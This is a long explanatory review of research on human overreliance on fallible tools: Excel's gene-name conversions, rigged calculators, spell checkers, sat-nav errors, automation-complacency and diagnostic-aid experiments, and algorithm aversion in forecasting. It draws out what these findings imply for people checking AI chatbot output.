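By 2020 the HGNC had decided to change the genes' names. It renamed 27 human genes, so that MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, told The Verge that Microsoft had little incentive to change a feature that so many other customers used. The new names protect even researchers who have never heard of the problem, as long as their data uses them. They could prevent a large share of the errors, since 2,419 of the 3,436 affected papers in the 2021 scan involved human genes.

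Excel still converts some gene names despite the renaming. When Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded gene names from a wide range of organisms into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them. Versions of Excel set to other languages also convert different symbols. The team found AGO2 changed to Aug-02, possibly because August is "agosto" in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Older data files also still contain the old symbols.

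Switching to another spreadsheet program can also prevent the error, but which programs are safe has changed over time. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names alone and LibreOffice converted them. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested the programs for their 2021 paper, Google Sheets converted the names, while LibreOffice and another free program, Gnumeric, did not. A researcher who moved to Google Sheets because of the 2016 results would have lost that protection, perhaps without noticing. Researchers did not abandon Excel, however. Figures in *Unlocking the potential of PubMed Central supplementary data files* show that Excel files held 86% of the database identifiers found in supplementary files for papers from 2018, and 87% for papers from 2023.

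Microsoft made its own change widely available in October 2023. Fifadra (2023) explained in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that users can now stop Excel from converting an unbroken string of letters and numbers into a date. They only have to change the setting once on each computer, whereas before they had to remember to take a precaution every time. But conversion is still the default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, so people who don't know about the problem have no reason to look for the setting. With conversion turned off, JAN1 stays as text, but JAN-1 may still become a date. The setting also doesn't work while Excel is running a macro (a stored sequence of commands), and several users complained under the announcement that Excel kept converting their data.

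Whether these changes have reduced the errors is unknown. The 2021 scan ended with papers from 2020, the year the HGNC announced the renaming, and no later scan appears to have been published. Ziemann set up a program to search new papers every month, which could supply more recent figures. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology*, a paper from 2026, still cites the 2016 scan for how common the problem is. A fall in the error rate after 2020 would not by itself show that researchers had become more careful, since the new gene names would prevent many errors even if nobody changed their habits.

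## Calculators, spelling checkers and satellite navigation

Many of the geneticists whose data Excel damaged had probably never heard of the problem. By contrast, most users of calculators, spelling checkers and satellite navigation (sat-nav) have mistyped a sum, seen a correct word underlined or received a bad direction. They already have the awareness that the prediction relies on, so experiments with these tools can show whether such users notice a wrong output.

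### Calculators that gave wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students an on-screen calculator secretly programmed to get certain problems wrong. Real calculators rarely make arithmetic mistakes, but they also show wrong answers when people press the wrong key or choose the wrong operation. The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student re-entered the whole calculation or overrode the calculator with the right answer.

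In the first experiment, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. For 1994 − 1942 it showed 60 instead of 52, and for 6,766 ÷ 12 it showed 648 instead of 563.83. Few students reacted, and only 4 of the 120 students given the faulty calculator mentioned any suspicion at the end. LaCour and colleagues then tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on small groups, and only the largest clearly raised suspicion. They used 120% in two more experiments. In the last one, they also offered good performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

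| Error added to the answer | Suspicious about 1994 − 1942 | Suspicious about 6,766 ÷ 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 of 94 users (21%) | 8 of 109 users (7%) |
| 120% | 53 of 87 users (61%) | 16 of 110 users (15%) |
| 120%, with a prize | 53 of 96 users (55%) | 28 of 94 users (30%) |

These figures may understate how many students accepted a wrong answer, because students who retyped the calculation, saw the same number and accepted it were still counted as suspicious.

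A large error made students more suspicious mainly when they had something to compare the answer with. Half of them saw bare numbers and half saw the same sums as everyday problems, so that 1994 − 1942 became the age of a grandmother born in 1942. When the error was 15%, the wording made no significant difference, presumably because a grandmother of 60 is believable. When the error was 120%, the grandmother was 114, and students who saw the everyday wording were much more likely to become suspicious than those who saw bare numbers. The larger error had no significant effect on students who saw only bare numbers, but this comparison between experiments is rough because the students in the first one attended a different university.

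Students who scored higher on a numeracy test were also more likely to become suspicious in all three experiments. In the second experiment, the calculator showed 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, and only 26 of the 99 students who used it for that problem reacted, although half of 0.9 has to be less than 1. Offering a small chance of winning $5 did not make students more suspicious, but that is a weak incentive.

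Students who became suspicious kept using the calculator just as often for later problems. They were significantly more likely than other students to catch later errors in the third experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether discovering one error makes people more alert to others.

### Spelling checkers and good writers

Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005), in *Does spell-checking software need a warning label?*, found that good writers weren't safe from a faulty spelling checker, even if knowledge protects people from a faulty calculator. They asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, with the spelling and grammar checker on for 37 and off for 28. They used the students' university admission test scores to divide them into stronger and weaker writers. The letter contained five real errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it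 flagged by mistake, and five real errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out".

When Word flagged real errors, both groups corrected more of them, and the weaker writers did about as well as the stronger ones. But mistaken flags led both groups to spoil correct text, and being a good writer gave no significant protection. In an example from Galletta and colleagues, Word suggested changing "regression" to "regressions" in "Multiple regression was run". A user who accepted the change would then see a flag on "was", change it to "were", and end up with a grammatical sentence that meant something else.

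The most surprising result concerned the errors that Word missed. Stronger writers found far more of these than weaker writers did when the checker was off, but when it was on they left nearly twice as many uncorrected and did no better than the weaker writers. They knew enough to recognise these errors but seem to have stopped looking where Word had drawn no wavy line. Knowing the right answer is therefore not enough if people check only the words that the tool flags.

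The experiment was small, and the researchers did not measure how reliable each student believed the checker to be, though they noted that users soon discover the software is imperfect. Despite the paper's title, they did not test a warning label. They suggested that a checker's obvious mistakes may help users by reminding them that it is fallible, but expected people to stay too trusting when its mistakes are less obvious.

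### Drivers who follow wrong directions

Sat-nav mistakes have had more publicity than those of calculators and spelling checkers because some have been fatal. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected 158 English-language news reports, published from 2010 onwards, of serious incidents involving navigation devices and apps. Fifty-two people died in these incidents. Drivers hit low bridges, got stranded on dirt roads and drove the wrong way along motorways. Where the researchers could tell, 78% of the incidents involved people from outside the area. One woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all".

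News reports show that people sometimes follow directions into danger, but they can't show how often. Journalists report an unknown share of the cases in which drivers follow wrong directions and almost none of those in which drivers reject them, since a driver who sees a lake ahead and stops isn't newsworthy. If drivers had followed 158 dangerous directions, the rate of overreliance would be 79% if sat-navs had given 200 such directions, but 0.008% if they had given 2 million.

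The 158 reports are not a representative sample of incidents either. Newspapers may favour fatal accidents, but some fatal crashes may be missed because there is no witness or other evidence that a sat-nav played a part. Lin and colleagues suggest that these biases may partly cancel out. Some incidents did not involve a wrong direction. Distraction contributed to 21 of the deadly ones, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The high share of outsiders is hard to interpret, because people probably use sat-nav more when away from home and the researchers could not classify the driver in 37% of incidents.

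Experiments can measure how often people follow a wrong direction because every participant receives the same one. Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, describe a 2013 simulator experiment in which a navigation aid gave five correct directions and then an instruction to make an illegal left turn. Despite clear signs, 79.5% of the drivers turned left, and 72.7% of those said they did so because of the device. Kennedy (2012), in *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task*, which probably describes the same experiment, reported that 59 of 76 participants failed to detect the sign. Most participants therefore missed the conflict between the sign and the device, rather than noticing it and choosing to follow the device.

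Security researchers found an even higher rate when they fed false positions to a phone running Google Maps while 40 people drove through an unfamiliar simulated city. All but two followed the phone to the wrong destination on all four trips. The other two noticed that the map did not match the road. One of them was driving on a highway past a petrol station when the phone showed a local road without one. Almost everyone noticed the phone lose its signal for about 30 seconds before the diversion, but they kept driving. In interviews, 95% said they had experienced GPS faults before, and the researchers thought this had made them more tolerant of odd behaviour. They may therefore have dismissed the lost signal as another minor fault. However, the drivers were in no danger in the simulator and might have looked around more carefully on a real road.

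Telling drivers how often a device is wrong may not help much. Kennedy and colleagues had 41 students study a route for 12 minutes and then drive it twice in a simulator, playing ambulance drivers. The researchers described the navigation aid as 75% reliable for one drive and 95% reliable for the other. The figure made no significant difference to the drivers' speed, time, distance or success. Drivers did better on the second drive whichever figure they had heard. The researchers attributed this to drivers finding the aid unreliable on the first drive and going back to the route they had learned. Practice in the simulator could also explain the improvement, since the researchers did not report how often drivers followed each wrong direction.

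### What gives an error away

With both calculators and sat-nav, people noticed an error when it conflicted with something they already knew or could see, such as how old a grandmother can be or what kind of road they were on. If a calculator gives 648 for 6,766 ÷ 12, a student who remembers only that calculators can mislead has no more reason to reject that answer than the correct one, 563.83. Students can catch this error, which 93% of users missed, by working out that 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600, so the answer must be less than 600.

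To detect a tool's error, a person needs some independent knowledge of the answer, even if it is only a rough estimate or what they see on a road sign. But people often use a tool because they lack that knowledge. *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice* (1991) describes an early field trial of route guidance in Berlin. Drivers often disregarded the advice on their regular journeys, where they were best able to judge a route for themselves, but they used it much more, and had a higher opinion of it, in unfamiliar areas.

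People's own knowledge can also lead them to reject good advice. Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz tested 48 Seattle drivers on simulated trips through Seattle and through an invented city with the same road layout for the US Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems and Commercial* (1998). The drivers started each trip with a $15 bonus and lost money for slow routes and heavy traffic. When the traffic reports were completely accurate, they lost an average of $10.34 in Seattle and $8.67 in the invented city. They requested about as many reports in both places over the whole experiment, so the researchers suspected that the drivers had discounted the reports in Seattle in favour of their own expectations about traffic.

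On later trips some of the reports were wrong. Drivers kept using reports that were accurate 71% of the time, but when accuracy was only 43%, they trusted their own judgment more than the system. Their trust fell after wrong reports and recovered, though not always fully, after correct ones. Experience can evidently teach people how far to rely on a tool when they quickly find out whether each output was right. These drivers found out by seeing the traffic on the next stretch of road, but someone who sends a letter containing an error that Word missed may never find out.

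### When following the tool is reasonable

For most uses of these tools, not checking is reasonable, because a check is only worth the effort if it prevents a greater loss. A wrong turn usually wastes a few minutes, and a misspelling in a message to a friend does no harm. The experimenters also planted far more errors than people normally encounter. LaCour's calculator got a third of the problems wrong in the first experiment, and Word was wrong about 10 of the 15 places that Galletta and colleagues studied in their letter. Accepting what a calculator shows has probably served students well for years, and Galletta's results don't mean that the checker makes ordinary letters worse overall.

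The tools also prevent mistakes. Macmillan's *Make spell checkers work for you*, part of a writing handbook, reports that spelling checkers have eliminated many once-common misspellings, but typical kinds of error still get through. The evidence on calculators is more mixed. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review, describes one study in which students who used calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, and another that found no significant difference.

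Some older drivers could lose a good deal of independence if they gave up sat-nav over occasional wrong directions. The University of Exeter's *How GPS helps older drivers stay on the roads* summarises a survey of 895 UK drivers over 65. Those with a poorer sense of direction relied more on GPS, and GPS users tended to drive more often. The survey can't show that GPS kept them driving, since people who drive more may have more use for it.

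Most drivers don't follow every sat-nav direction. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019) cites research that describes GPS use as a skill, because drivers have to cope with map errors, badly timed instructions and other routine problems. TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* reports a 2026 survey of 1,601 UK drivers by the RAC, a motoring organisation. Among those who used sat-nav, 89% said they sometimes ignored its directions, and 12% said they followed them without question. Of those who ignored directions, 84% said the decision had worked out well, though they could not know how long the recommended route would have taken. These drivers were mostly trying to save time, so their answers don't show that they would spot a dangerous direction.

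Drivers have good reason to check sat-nav directions against signs for one-way streets and low bridges, because a mistake can kill someone and reading a sign takes a second. In the RAC survey, 11% of users said their sat-nav had directed them the wrong way down a one-way street. The experiment with the illegal left turn suggests that many drivers could miss the sign even if they know that sat-navs make mistakes. Kennedy and colleagues report that in 2013 Fairbanks airport in Alaska barricaded an access road because so many drivers had followed Apple Maps past signs and a gate, on a route that included the main runway. TaxiPoint reports that Google and Apple agreed in November 2024 to change their spoken directions after a head-on collision near Milton Keynes killed two drivers, one of whom had apparently followed incorrect sat-nav directions the wrong way along the road.

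## Automation experiments: operators who have seen the machine fail

Psychologists studied how people supervise automated systems in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. Their experiments test the prediction more closely than the calculator and sat-nav experiments do, because participants know that the automation can fail and have a reliable way to check it. In some, the researchers also chose which participants would see it fail before the test.

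### Several tasks at once

In the standard experiment, a person does several tasks at a computer while an automated aid handles one of them. The aid might monitor a set of gauges and signal when one goes out of range. The person can read the gauges too, but this takes attention away from the other tasks. At some point the experimenters make the aid fail. If the aid doesn't signal a problem and the person misses it too, researchers call this an omission error. If the aid recommends the wrong action and the person follows the advice, they call this a commission error, which is the clearest form of overreliance.

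In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people run a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or switched between the two every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied. The researchers attributed this to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate warrants.

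Participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and participants missed them because they were attending to something else. The main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, so it doesn't by itself show that rarer failures are harder to catch.

Complacency can also set in without a series of failures. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) describes an experiment in which the automation failed just once. In most versions of the task, more participants caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than when it came in the last 10.

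### Users who knew the aid was fallible

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

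| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

A lack of awareness can't explain these errors. Of the 40 students with the aid, 37 recalled afterwards that it was not fully reliable. On average, the students thought it gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they overestimated its error rate threefold. They still followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

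Nevertheless, the aid's benefits more than made up for the errors it caused. Students who used it responded correctly to about 94% of the events it handled properly, compared with 82% for students who had to spot the same events unaided. The students also had little reason to try harder, since they were taking part for course credit and faced no penalty for mistakes.

Students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The correlation with following wrong instructions was 0.66. Skitka's table of correlations suggests that students who thought the aid less reliable made fewer errors, but the accompanying text says the opposite.

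Every student with the aid had heard that it could make mistakes, so the experiment shows how much overreliance remained after the warning, but not how much the warning helped. A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, compared different kinds of instruction. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and another that they had to. They told a third group that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described the two errors that result, and explained how to avoid them.

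Students in the "could check" group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average, those in the "must check" group followed 3.31, and those who had learned about overreliance followed 2.59. Only the third group's result differed significantly from the others. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor adding a second crew member made a significant difference. Nothing the experimenters tried reduced the number of missed events.

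Learning about their own likely mistakes helped students more than being ordered to check, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka did not report whether they also rejected more of the correct instructions, so the improvement may have come partly from general caution.

### Being told and finding out

The experiments that most directly test the prediction were done in Berlin, where researchers separated the effect of hearing that an aid can fail from the effect of seeing it fail. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a part broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which appeared for 10 seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record a carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to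 a signal that appeared at random. They had already practised diagnosing faults without the aid, so they knew what to look for.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed results from 23 engineering students. The experimenters told all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for about half the students and missed two of the ten faults for the rest. The experimenters gave the second group feedback to make sure they noticed the misses. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

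The students who had experienced missed alarms in training checked about a third more readings per minute while the aid was silent, and only 18.2% of them overlooked the tenth fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. By the thirteenth fault, the difference had almost vanished because the share of the warned group who overlooked the fault had fallen to 22.2%. These students had now seen the aid miss a fault too, and they seem to have learned about as much from that one failure as the other group had from two in training. The groups were so small that each student accounts for about 10 percentage points, but the difference on the tenth fault is too large to attribute to chance.

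But the lesson did not carry over to the aid's other function. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all participants followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. In an earlier experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did the reverse and exposed participants to wrong diagnoses in training. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that the aid could fail, but they were no more watchful when it was silent. Bahner and colleagues consider it sensible to judge each of a machine's functions separately, since one may be reliable when another is not. It also means that people have to encounter each kind of failure to learn to watch for it.

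Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a larger test of how experiencing wrong diagnoses affects people. All 88 engineering students heard that the aid was imperfect and that they must check it. For half, its first diagnosis in the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows the result alongside those of Bahner and colleagues.

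| Failure met beforehand | Error in the test | Only warned | Warned and met the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed alarms | Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis | 20.4% | 4.5% |

Rates of following a wrong diagnosis differed so much between the two experiments that only comparisons within each row are reliable. In the last row, nine of the 44 people who had only been warned followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis. This is good evidence that first-hand experience of failure can greatly reduce overreliance, at least when the same kind of failure happens again.

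Skitka's students also had first-hand experience with an aid that failed in about one event in eight, but it doesn't seem to have protected them. A likely reason is that they often couldn't tell when they had made a mistake. If they missed a gauge in the red zone, it returned to normal after 10 seconds. In the Berlin simulation, a wrong repair left the warning light on, and participants had to keep the system stable by hand until they found the real fault. The Berlin students had also trained for much longer, so feedback may not fully explain the difference.

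### Looking without seeing

Some people followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis after doing every check they were supposed to do. In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Despite an explicit warning to check, 18 of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 students had opened all the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

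Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual speed. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the final decision and asked participants what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped part of the check and five had completed it. Four of those five could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only one participant knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason.

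Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had completed the check. They could truthfully have said in a survey that they always verify. Reminding them to check would not have helped, because they did check but missed the error. After a long run of correct diagnoses, they still opened the readings out of routine but no longer took in what the readings showed.

### Trust recovers, but checking can persist

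In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues also tracked trust and checking over the two-hour sessions. Participants rated their trust in the aid at intervals on a 10-point scale. Among people who had not yet seen the aid fail, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks. When it then failed, their trust fell sharply to slightly below where it had started. People who saw the aid fail at the beginning lost trust immediately and still trusted it less after five correct diagnoses in a row. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. A second failure at the end lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

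People who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference lasted for the whole session, even though their trust recovered. Someone who had measured only trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

The experiment doesn't show how long the habit would last. None of the 22 people who saw five correct diagnoses after a failure followed the final wrong one, compared with two of the 22 who saw 20 correct diagnoses. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean the habit was starting to fade. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real workplaces such effects develop over months and years.

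These participants could not switch to another aid or leave the task, so they could act on falling trust only by checking more closely. In forecasting experiments, people can stop using an algorithm altogether, and many do after seeing it make a mistake.

### Experts and instructions

Professional training does not remove the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which an alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

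Manzey and colleagues cite another simulator experiment, in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Compared with flying without the aid, the pilots made more correct decisions when its information was right but fewer when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended what to do than when it only described where the ice was.

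In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found the same of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. They wrote that automation bias also affects teams and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Training can still reduce the errors. In Skitka's second experiment, a short lesson on overreliance cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed by about a third, and the Berlin researchers achieved a larger reduction by letting people see the aid fail. Some people kept making the error in both cases.

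### Why rare failures are harder to catch

Much of this research suggests that as automation becomes more reliable, people miss a larger share of its failures. When an aid fails often, the person monitoring it regularly finds errors and so has a reason to keep checking. When it seldom fails, nearly every check confirms that it was right, so the person reasonably gives more attention to other work. A missed failure with no visible consequences looks like another success, and the person monitors even less. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which each correct recommendation raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary.

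Suppose a person uses one of two aids for 500 cases. One aid fails once in 10 cases and the other once in 500. Accepting a wrong output costs $100, and a check costs $1 and finds 80% of errors. The shares of cases that the person checks are invented for illustration, but the rest follows from them.

| | Fails once in 10 | Fails once in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 500 cases | 50 | 1 |
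| Chance of at least one failure in the first 20 cases | 88% | 4% |
| Expected loss that one check prevents | $8.00 | $0.16 |
| Share of cases checked (assumed) | 90% | 10% |
| Share of failures caught | 72% | 8% |
| Expected failures accepted | 14 | 0.92 |

A person using the first aid soon learns from experience that it fails, and every check is worth far more than it costs. If trust takes about 20 correct cases to recover, as it did in the Berlin experiment, the aid will usually fail again before then. A person using the second aid will probably see no failure for weeks, and checking every case would waste money unless accepting an error cost more than $625.

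Overreliance rises from 28% with the first aid to 92% with the second, but the number of errors accepted falls from 14 to about one, so the second aid is still much safer. Someone who never checked the second aid would accept only one error in 500 cases. To do as well with the first, they would have to catch 49 of its 50 errors.

The experimental evidence for this pattern is less complete than the reasoning. Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which highly and consistently reliable systems made people complacent. But in the larger Berlin experiment, people were about as likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones (13.6%) as after 20 (11.4%). Perhaps 20 is too few to make a difference. An aid that fails once in 500 cases is hard to study in a laboratory, because 500 cases would take 50 hours at the pace of that experiment.

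### AI models that err less often

As AI models make fewer mistakes, their users get less of the experience that helped the Berlin students. Someone who used an early chatbot every day probably ran into obvious errors within a week. A new user of a better model may go months without noticing one, and will know about hallucinations mainly from warnings and news stories. The students who had only been warned were in much the same position, and they overlooked more missed alarms and followed more wrong diagnoses than those who had seen the same kind of failure.

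How well the comparison holds depends on how people use AI. Someone who reads one important answer with nothing else to do resembles the participants whose only task was monitoring, who caught failures well. Someone who supervises several AI agents while answering email is much closer to the standard set-up. People who have already formed their own view may not be complacent at all, since people in Berger and colleagues' datasets who had done so mostly stuck to their view.

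In other ways chatbot users are worse off than the operators in these experiments. The operators had instruments that were always right and a few clicks away, and they had trained for hours to interpret them. Checking a chatbot's account of a tax rule may mean finding the rule and understanding it. Even small differences in effort affected how much people checked in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, where participants did 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex. Chatbot users may also never find out that an answer was wrong, whereas a wrong repair in the Berlin simulation left a red light on the screen.

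This narrow learning may matter even more for general-purpose AI. The life-support aid had two main functions, and seeing one fail did not make people more careful about the other. A chatbot can write code, summarise contracts and suggest drug doses. Someone who has caught it inventing a citation may check every later citation and still accept its arithmetic. No experiment described here tested this with a chatbot, and users may generalise more readily from one error when all the answers come in the same form from the same system.

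AI's reliability varies from task to task, which could help users stay alert. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people stayed more alert when reliability changed every 10 minutes. But they could see the failures on their screens if they looked, whereas a chatbot's user may not notice that its reliability has changed.

People should still accept fewer errors overall as AI becomes more reliable, provided they keep using it for the same things. In the example above, the person accepted about one-fifteenth as many errors with the better aid. That gain would disappear if they used it for 15 times as many cases, or for decisions in which a mistake did 15 times as much harm.

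## Forecasting experiments: people who drop an algorithm after seeing it err

Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it forecasts better than the human alternative. Experiments on algorithm aversion are the strongest evidence for the prediction that public awareness of AI errors will reduce overreliance, because researchers chose at random who would see the errors, and the people who saw them used the algorithm less.

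### Betting on a model or on oneself

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts. In three of them, participants read about business-school applicants and predicted how well each later did compared with classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of airline passengers departing from them. The researchers built a statistical model for each task, using the same information participants received. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the applicants, and 90% to 97% larger for the states.

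The largest experiment used the airline task and had 1,036 online participants. One group made 10 practice forecasts and saw the correct answer after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts with the correct answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Before one paid forecast, everyone then chose whether the model's answer or their own would count. It earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the number in each group who bet on the model.

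| Forecasts seen in practice | Participants | Bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on the model, compared with 43% of those who had. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Seeing their own errors, which were about twice as big as the model's, did not make people less willing to bet on their own forecasts.

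About 90% of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and their own saw the model do better. They were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in two of the other three experiments that varied what people saw, while in the third the difference could have been due to chance. In one experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

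### How seeing errors made decisions worse

Watching the model made participants' expectations more realistic in one respect. In the large airline experiment, people with no practice thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen it perform estimated about 15 or 16, closer to the true figure of 6. People who expect awareness to reduce overreliance have this kind of correction in mind.

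Participants needed to know whether the model was better than they were, and seeing its errors had not changed that. Those who saw both sets of forecasts still expected the model to be more accurate, with an average error of 6.5 ranks against 8.3 for their own forecasts, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also bet on the human. People seem to choose an algorithm only when it looks clearly better, and a few visible mistakes can remove that advantage.

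Participants would have earned an average of 49 cents with the model's forecast and 30 cents with their own. If those averages applied whichever option people chose, the fall from 57% to 43% in the share choosing the model would have cut the average bonus from about 41 cents to 38. The loss is small across the group, but each person who switched gave up about 40% of the expected bonus.

People who drop a model this way are underrelying on it. They accept none of its bad forecasts, so their overreliance falls to zero, but they also lose its good ones. The experiments also can't show whether participants would have recognised a bad forecast, because they had to choose whether to use the model before seeing the forecasts that counted. Similarly, someone who stops using a chatbot after one bad answer avoids its errors, but may be worse off if they turn to a less reliable website or their own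 guess.

### What people think before they see an error

People don't start out hostile to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then let them revise the guess after seeing advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those who thought it came from other participants moved 30%. The stated source of the advice had a similar effect on forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

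Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task without showing anyone how the model had performed. 88% chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own forecast. The researchers argue that this is consistent with algorithm aversion, because their participants had not yet seen the algorithm err. In the earlier experiments, people who saw no record of the model's performance also either preferred the model or were evenly split.

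Professionals were less receptive to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same kind of advice to 70 US national security professionals, who discounted it heavily whether they thought it came from an algorithm or from people. Most of the advice was good, so discounting it made their forecasts less accurate than those of ordinary participants who received algorithmic advice.

Two large meta-analyses suggest that people's attitude to AI before they see it err depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, such as predicting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a slight aversion to AI on average, about a fifth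 of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the kind of task and the name researchers used for the AI.

The two sets of experiments are consistent if people use an algorithm when they think it is better than the alternative. Seeing it err can change their minds, but an error would reduce use less when the alternative looks even worse. Someone who can't read Japanese, for example, may keep using a translation tool after noticing several mistakes.

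### Keeping the model but adjusting it

The choice in the 2015 experiments was all or nothing. Aversion was much weaker when people could make small changes to the algorithm's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test. They told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but did not show them its errors this time. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

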